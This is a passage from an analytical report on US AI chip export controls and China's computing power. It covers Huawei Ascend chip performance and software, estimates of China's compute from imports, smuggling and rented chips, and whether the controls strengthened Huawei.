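The 910C did about 90% as much work as the H100 at both stages, more than its rating of 0.8 H100e suggests. Converting the model to 8-bit whole numbers, which the chip handles well, hardly changed the model's scores on 16 standard tests.

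Zuo and colleagues emphasise that the 910C generated 1.29 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of peak speed, compared with 1.10 for the H100. This comparison favours the 910C, because generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the two chips have almost the same amount. For each terabyte per second of bandwidth, the 910C generated about 607 tokens per second and the H100 about 648.

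The results come from different tests with different settings, and Huawei's engineers had tuned the software for this one model. The generation figures for both the Huawei chip and the H100 are based on an assumed 70% success rate for guessing the next token in advance, which speeds up generation. The 910C's speed fell to 538 tokens a second when each user had to receive a token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50. The evaluation covers speed and accuracy but not electricity, cost or breakdowns, and it does not include Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the CloudMatrix's real competitor.

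### Huawei's record in training

Training is harder than inference because thousands of chips must work on one job for weeks, and a single failure can stop them all. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, describes the best-documented large training run on Ascend. It reports training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0% of their theoretical peak throughput, a measure known as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). An earlier version of the software had reached 18.9% on about 4,000 chips.

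Huawei chose the model to suit the chips. Its engineers simulated around 10,000 designs on the 910B and picked the one that ran best. The simulator predicted the time for a training step to within about 10%. Ascend chips have high arithmetic speed relative to their memory and link bandwidth, so the engineers favoured wide layers, which do more arithmetic on the data they load. A laboratory that wants to keep its existing design can't tune its model to the chip this way.

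Pangu's 30% is higher than the 21% in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, but the B300 used there has a far higher peak. At 21%, a B300 does about 470 trillion useful operations a second, more than a 910B could do at 100%. The two percentages probably also measure different things. Pangu uses 39 billion parameters per token and processed 1.46 million tokens a second, so by the simple formula each chip did about 57 trillion useful operations a second, less than 20% of the 910B's peak of perhaps 300 to 400 trillion. Huawei may have included arithmetic that the formula omits, such as comparing each token with earlier ones.

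Tokens per second are easier to compare than MFU and give a much better idea of what a buyer gets. At Huawei's rate, training on a trillion tokens would take almost eight days. DeepSeek reported 3.7 days per trillion for V3, a model of similar size, on 2,048 H800s. Huawei used about three times as many chips and got less than half the speed, so each Ascend chip processed about a sixth as many tokens per second as an H800. Much of this gap is due to the H800's higher peak performance and DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic in training, so it cannot all be attributed to Huawei's software.

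### CANN and the cost of leaving CUDA

Huawei first released CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, in 2018. CANN has a driver that controls the chip, a runtime that schedules its work, and libraries of routines for common operations. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a general programming framework, and an adapter passes their instructions to CANN. Zuo and colleagues say this makes porting existing work "almost friction-free".

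Moving CUDA code to Ascend can be fairly easy. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that understands and generates images, which its developers trained, tested and served entirely on Ascend. They imported one module that redirected the program's CUDA calls to Huawei's chips, so they did not have to rewrite each call. They still had to adapt to different routines and work around each chip's limited memory, which was their main constraint in training.

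*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports a much worse experience with newer and more complicated models. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller relative of the main V4 model, on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. This took twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Yu also had to switch off several features that would have made the models faster, because they gave wrong results or crashed.

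One fault silently corrupted the model's output when Yu split the model between two groups of chips. Others appeared only with the first real request, after the system had started normally. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes failed with error codes that gave no usable explanation, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The text service worked best with about four streams of requests. With six, each ran at about a fifth of the speed.

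Both models eventually worked, and one matched its reference scores on two standard tests. Yu concludes that engineering time costs more than the hardware. The study covers one server and one generation of software, and the models used the least mature parts of that software. Yu also didn't run the same jobs on Nvidia chips, so the study can't show how much of the trouble was specific to Huawei.

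Huawei's CANN software should become easier to use as more people adopt it, because large customers find faults that Huawei then fixes. Nvidia's CUDA improved the same way. Huawei has published much of CANN's source code, and the Ascend 950 has new circuits that support CUDA's style of programming. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of more than four million CANN developers, still far fewer than use CUDA. Epoch AI judges that CANN is years behind CUDA and says Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

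### Which laboratories use Ascend

Ascend's best-known failure is DeepSeek's experience in 2025. Three people told the Financial Times that officials had encouraged the company to use Ascend after it released R1, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for running the model. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that the problems delayed a launch planned for May. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that critics faulted Ascend for unstable chips, slower links and inferior software.

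The account comes from unnamed sources, but it is consistent with Huawei's success with Pangu. Huawei could adapt its model to the chips and fix its own software, while DeepSeek was trying to train a model of its own design.

DeepSeek has since moved closer to Chinese hardware. Fortune (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company said the number format of its V3.1 model suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips". Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before it released V4 in April 2026, and that Nvidia and AMD did not get the same early access. *DeepSeek-V4* confirms that the company tested its method of spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, and that models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with it. But DeepSeek published only the CUDA version of that code, and the Ascend test does not show that it trained V4 on Ascend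 chips.

| Model | Use of Ascend | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Trained | Huawei's technical paper |
| Intern Lumina U2 | Trained and run | Developers' technical paper |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Run | Huawei's tests |
| DeepSeek R2 | Training failed | Unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek-V4 family | Run | DeepSeek's paper and Yu's tests |
| Zhipu's models | Reportedly trained | Reports that McFaul and Bresnick mention |

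There is strong evidence, some of it from outside Huawei, that Ascend chips can run leading models. These papers show that models can also be trained on Ascend chips, but they do not show that an independent laboratory has trained a leading language model on them as quickly or reliably as on Nvidia chips.

### Orders at home and interest abroad

Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, based on orders already received from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's data centre business earned that much in about ten days in the quarter to October. The orders show that Chinese companies find Ascends useful enough to buy, but not that they prefer them, because Washington and Beijing both restrict the alternatives. The chip in greatest demand, the 950PR, is mainly for running AI models rather than training them.

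*Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Malaysia was leaning towards Ascend 910Cs in September 2026 for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). Malaysia would be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones, but it had signed nothing and the number of chips was unclear. If half of the money went on chips at $9,400 each, it would buy about 26,000, or 6% of the 910Cs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei can't meet demand in China, so selling these chips to Malaysia would leave that many fewer for Chinese customers.

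In 2025 the US government warned that using the 910C anywhere in the world could violate its export rules. Those rules forbid people to buy, use or service goods they know were made or supplied in breach of the controls. The warning is easiest to justify for 910Cs with dies from the Sophgo order. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also apply to dies from SMIC, because SMIC uses American machines.

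Washington has little power to enforce the warning inside China, where nearly all Ascends are. It has more influence over Malaysia, which since November 2026 has needed American licences for most advanced Nvidia chips. A Malaysian data centre that bought Ascends could risk losing future supplies of Nvidia chips. The licence requirement may also make Huawei more attractive, because Washington can't cut off its supply as easily, but it can't explain Malaysia's interest in September, two months before the rule. Stan notes that no government has yet tested the warning by openly defying it.

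## What the controls have done to China's computing power and chip industry

Chinese companies get computing power from Huawei's chips and from foreign chips that they import legally, obtain through smugglers, or rent abroad. Adding up these four sources gives a rough idea of how much computing power China has under the controls. Working out how much it would have had without them is much harder.

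### China's computing power at the end of 2025

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source separately, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Subtotal in China | 1.8 million | – |
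| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| For comparison: United States | about 14 million | – |

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch estimate of a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), so these shares would give the United States roughly 14.4 million and China roughly 2 million.

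The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS banned the chips in October 2023. Those two models made up a third of the computing power China imported legally, because Nvidia had barely reduced their processing speed.

Huawei accounts for 78% of the computing power of Chinese-designed chips. The next largest supplier is Alibaba's chip company T-Head, with about 70,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei's share doesn't measure what Chinese factories can make, because Huawei got millions of its dies from TSMC.

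The figure for rented chips is the least certain. It comes from a simulation based on known projects, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. The most important known project is a cluster that ByteDance and the American company Oracle built in Johor, Malaysia. Chinese companies can probably use these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. During training, chips exchange data mostly with each other, so being in the same building matters far more than being close to China.

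Two other figures provide a rough check. A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from the computing power that China's models seem to need and also got about 2.8 million. A reader commenting on the article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to ChinaTalk's subtotal for chips in China, but only 800,000 if it is for 8-bit arithmetic.

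Epoch AI's higher central estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100e, would raise the amount in China to 2 million and the total to about 3 million. New evidence could move the smuggling figure either way. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips in additional warehouses. If so, Epoch's list of suspected cases loses its second-largest entry. But SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, which would be over 1.1 million chips at about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server. That figure is a year more recent than Epoch's and may include H800s that buyers imported legally.

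### How large is the American lead?

Published estimates of the American lead in computing power differ widely. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the US share of advanced AI chips in 2024 at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. The China analyst Dan Wang estimates the ratio at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that China will own less than 5% as much computing power as America in 2026, a ratio of more than twenty to one.

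Much of this disagreement is about what to count. The table's figures give a ratio of eight to one for chips inside China and five to one with rented chips included. King counts only what China owns, and American companies also own many chips in other countries. King estimates that renting could already add more than 60% to China's own computing power, close to the 56% that ChinaTalk's figures imply.

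China seems to have a greater shortage of chips than of data centres to put them in. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. China has 43% of America's data-centre capacity but only about an eighth of its AI computing power. This comparison is rough, because many data centres hold ordinary servers and published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. The gap is just as wide at individual sites. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China, and estimates that it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

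### What was expected in 2026 and what arrived

Earlier in 2026, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to 320,000 Nvidia B300s during the year. That is about 800,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of roughly 375,000 to 1.5 million. He expected licensed H200s to provide about 60% of the total and Ascends made in China about 25%.

| Source | Forecast (H100e) | Later estimates (H100e) |
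|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | about 480,000 | 40,000 to 89,000 by the autumn |
| Ascends made in China | about 200,000 | 880,000 for the whole year |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through front companies | about 120,000 | perhaps 550,000 |

For H200s, the lower figure is Grunewald's 11 November estimate of how many had entered mainland China. The higher figure is based on the $2.4 billion of sales that Nvidia announced six days later. Both may be right, because Beijing made companies keep most of their chips in Hong Kong. By either figure, China received less than a fifth of the H200s in the forecast, mainly because of Beijing's import policy.

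The figure for Ascends is Epoch's estimate, and it is much higher than the forecast largely because Epoch thinks Huawei had plenty of foreign memory left and could sell hundreds of thousands of chips with slower memory. Epoch's estimate for only the Ascends with Chinese HBM is about 120,000 H100e, which is below the forecast.

The smuggling figure is a rough conversion. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026 customs data. At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, that would buy 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e. Some of these servers may not contain AI chips, although many probably do, given their average price.

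If the later estimates are right, China will acquire about 1.5 million H100e in 2026, almost twice the central forecast, despite getting so few H200s. That would nearly double China's total. But the American company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, slightly more than China's total at the end of 2025.

China's rented computing power was growing quickly until November. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a forecast that it would rise from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. BIS issued its remote access rule three weeks later. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia then told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants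 were trying to sell their chips. The forecast for 2027 is therefore probably far too high.

### Scarcity at Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers have complained about the controls for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to TIME.

DeepSeek was better prepared than most. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, and then spent about $180 million on two data centres. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips at the time. DeepSeek later trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory can do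 without American chips, and better evidence that the controls took time to have an effect.

By November 2026 DeepSeek was rationing its service. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports that the company had cut off long conversations, capped daily use and limited message length for people who don't pay. American companies also limit free users, so rationing alone doesn't prove that the controls caused the shortage. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026, and serving them would strain even a much larger supply of chips.

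Scarcity also leads companies to use unusual suppliers. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The company renting them out normally distributes drones, and its own supplier reportedly belongs to a business that sells alcohol over the internet. Moonshot disputes the documents.

A more useful response is to make models that need less computing power. Kyle Chan described several Chinese methods to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026. An ordinary language model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a great deal of computation in long texts. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" first uses a little computation to guess which earlier tokens matter, then makes the full comparison only with those. If a model picks 2,000 tokens out of 128,000, it does about a sixty-fourth of the full comparisons,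 plus the work of choosing. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has adopted the method, and Moonshot has developed a different one for texts of up to a million tokens.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes this focus on efficiency partly to limited computing power, but also to a shortage of capital and Beijing's priorities. Every AI company wants lower costs, so it is hard to say how much of this work Chinese laboratories would have done anyway. The laboratories publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them too, and the United States gains more from these methods because it has more chips.

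### The gap between Chinese and American models

In November 2026 Wang put the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing that most people put the gap at about seven months, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. Both figures are expert judgements. Measuring the gap would mean comparing the dates on which American and Chinese models first reached the same score on a particular test. The closest example is Zhipu's open-weight model for cyberattacks, about five months behind its American counterpart.

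The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a country with a seventh of another's computing power is about two years behind it (2.5²·¹ ≈ 7). If computing power alone determined model quality, Chinese models would lag by about two years instead of seven months.

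Distillation explains part of the difference, because it lets Chinese developers copy some results of American computing power without having it. In November 2026 American companies were trying to stop distillation while Washington restricted rented chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two efforts as together threatening tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. If the gap widens in 2027, as some analysts expect, it will be very hard to tell which effort caused it.

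Money and talent also contribute to America's lead in AI. Wang notes that American laboratories earn far more than Chinese ones and can attract many of the world's best AI engineers, including some from China. But he adds that Chinese researchers go to America partly for its computing power, so the controls may account for some of the advantage in talent. They did not create the original American lead, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first AI chip controls, before they could have held anyone back.

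The gap between the best models may also be the wrong measure of America's advantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the real advantage is the amount of computing power America can use to run models. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies to write software or do research is more capable. By this standard, rationing at DeepSeek matters more than its place in a ranking.

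### Did the controls build up Huawei?

Jensen Huang argues that restricting Nvidia speeds up China's progress towards self-reliance. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument for H20 sales in 2025. Some Chinese analysts expect the same effect. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks a long halt in H200 sales could speed up the shift to domestic chips.

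Others doubt that sales would slow Huawei. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that H200 sales help Chinese laboratories in the short term but don't appear to be changing China's drive to make its own chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) argues that the controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of expanding and make it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

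Huang's claim depends on three premises:

1. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia.
2. Because of the controls, their money and engineering effort went to Huawei instead.
3. Huawei was short of customers and not of chips to sell them.

**Would China have stayed with Nvidia?** Chinese companies clearly preferred Nvidia, which had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Blablová and Rahman also found that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024. Its developer, iFlytek, had been on the Entity List since 2019, so in this case American restrictions probably did push a customer towards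 Huawei.

The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry before the controls, and it would have supported a Chinese rival to Nvidia without them. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its 2017 AI plan identified hardware as one of the country's weaknesses. Huawei had also announced its first Ascend chips before the United States put it on the Entity List.

It is less clear that Beijing would have blocked Nvidia's chips, as it did in 2025 and 2026, if Washington had never restricted them. Officials could refuse H200s partly because Huawei's chips had become a tolerable substitute, and they had good reason to distrust a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time. The controls contributed to both conditions. Beijing's import limits are therefore good evidence that selling more chips now won't restore China's dependence on American chips, but weaker evidence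 about what would have happened without the controls.

Some of the money went to Huawei, whose revenue from AI chips is growing quickly. Blablová and Rahman report that the company has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their programs from CUDA to Ascend, and the faults these engineers fix should make the software better for everyone.

But Chinese companies mostly looked for other ways to get foreign chips. According to ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and rented chips provided the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s by the end of 2025, about twice the 700,000 provided by Huawei. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. They kept using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, for their most difficult work, so their engineers put less work into Huawei's platform than its sales suggest.

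Huawei was probably short of customers in 2019 and 2020. TSMC was still making its dies, but customers could buy Nvidia's chips freely, and CSET found no Chinese military orders for high-end Ascends. By 2026, Huawei could not make enough chips to fill its orders. American policy had brought it customers but had also taken away its manufacturer and then restricted its memory supply, so more demand could not increase its output much that year.

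The performance of Huawei's chips also fits badly with the idea that the controls helped. These are the 16-bit speeds that Blablová and Rahman give for each company's leading chips:

| Year | Huawei (trillion operations per second) | Nvidia (trillion operations per second) | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 256 | 125 | 205% |
| 2020 | 256 | 312 | 82% |
| 2022 | 376 | 989 | 38% |
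| 2024 | 752 | 2,250 | 33% |

Huawei's chips had better specifications than Nvidia's in 2019, before Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, but have been well behind since 2022. The loss of TSMC can't explain all of this relative decline, because the AI boom also led Nvidia to improve unusually fast in these years. But nothing in the table suggests that restrictions made Huawei's chips more competitive.

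The controls hurt Huawei's Chinese rivals, which may also have helped Huawei. In 2022 the Shanghai company Biren announced the BR100, a chip slightly faster on paper than the H100. Biren needed TSMC to make it, but the controls prevented that. ChinaTalk estimates that Biren has sold about 12,000 chips in all. Huawei had lost access to TSMC two years earlier and had already started moving production to SMIC.

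### Demand and capacity after 2028

Huang's argument is more convincing over a longer period. A chip factory takes years to build and equip, and its owner needs to be fairly confident that customers will buy the output. With Nvidia largely out of the Chinese market, SMIC and CXMT can count on orders from Huawei, and Huawei can count on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. High prices bring in money for new factories even while output is low. In this view, those factories will end the shortage of 2026, so the shortage is a poor guide to the controls' long-term effect.

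*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of the research firm Rhodium Group, shows how much this could matter by comparing two American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies can rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, Washington enforces its controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows computing power in the United States as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use.

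| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If American policy has no influence on Chinese chipmaking, the stricter policy gives the larger lead in every case. But if Huang is right that strict controls turn slow growth into quick growth, a looser policy with slow growth and a stricter one with quick growth both give a lead of five to one in 2030. Strict controls would then have produced a larger lead in the late 2020s but not in 2030, and would leave China with a much stronger chip industry afterwards. In the looser case, however, some of China's computing power would be in American clouds, and Washington could still cut it off.

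The two outcomes would be equal only if the controls made the whole difference between slow and quick growth, which is unlikely. The Chinese government already pays for chip factories without waiting for customers, so assured demand adds to state money that would have been available anyway. Chinese chipmakers also can't buy EUV scanners, however much money they have. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom expert, told Tao that China had expanded its production of mainstream chips but still lacked the most advanced lithography machines.

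Assured demand helps Huawei most if its suppliers can still buy foreign chipmaking tools. Chip controls encourage SMIC and CXMT to expand, and gaps in the tool controls allow them to do so. The risk that the US builds up a rival is greatest when it controls chips strictly and tools loosely, as it broadly did from 2022 to 2024.

### What would have happened without the controls?

In one of the few explicit estimates, AI Futures Project tentatively says that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without export controls, so a company with a fixed budget can buy only 62% as much. Applied to ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, this estimate implies that China would have had about 4.5 million without the controls, and that the American lead would have been about three to one instead of five to one. On this estimate the controls matter a great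 deal, but the United States would have been well ahead without them because its companies spend so much more.

The calculation is crude. Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips, or less if Beijing had steered them towards Huawei. A better estimate would need several kinds of data, some of which already exist:

| What is unknown | Data that could help |
|---|---|
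| How many foreign chips Chinese companies would have bought | Orders and spending plans from before each rule, and licence applications |
| How many they use now | Cloud companies' customer records, customs data, satellite images |
| What Chinese chipmakers gained | Revenue, research spending and patents for each company |
| What Beijing would have allowed | Dated import approvals and purchasing rules |

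Cloud records would remove the most uncertainty. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would say. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule could give BIS some of this information. Customs data are already public, and Juniewicz used them in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* to find the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records.

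The best sources on Chinese chipmakers are their annual reports and the prospectuses they publish before listing on a stock exchange. ChinaTalk expects several designers to list soon. Researchers could use these documents to compare designers that lost access to TSMC with those that had always used Chinese factories, or to check whether research spending rose faster at AI chip companies than at makers of chips the controls don't affect. Patent counts need more care, because Chinese subsidies have rewarded companies for filing patents of little value.

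Customers can be compared in a similar way. iFlytek lost easy access to American chips when the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019, while most other Chinese AI companies could buy them until 2022 or 2023. If the controls drive companies to Huawei, those listed early should have switched earlier, which could be checked against the hardware that developers name in their technical papers. The comparison is imperfect because many listed companies sell to the police or the armed forces, and the Chinese government may have pressed them to buy Chinese chips anyway.

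Sales figures could mislead even a careful study, because when Huawei is already selling every Ascend chip it can make, losing Nvidia as a competitor raises the price of the chips rather than the number sold. The H20 ban of April to July 2025 would be a good test, because it began suddenly and ended within months. If buyers turned to Huawei, Ascend prices or waiting times should have risen that spring and eased after July. The price increases of 2026 are less useful as evidence, because memory was becoming more expensive at the same time.
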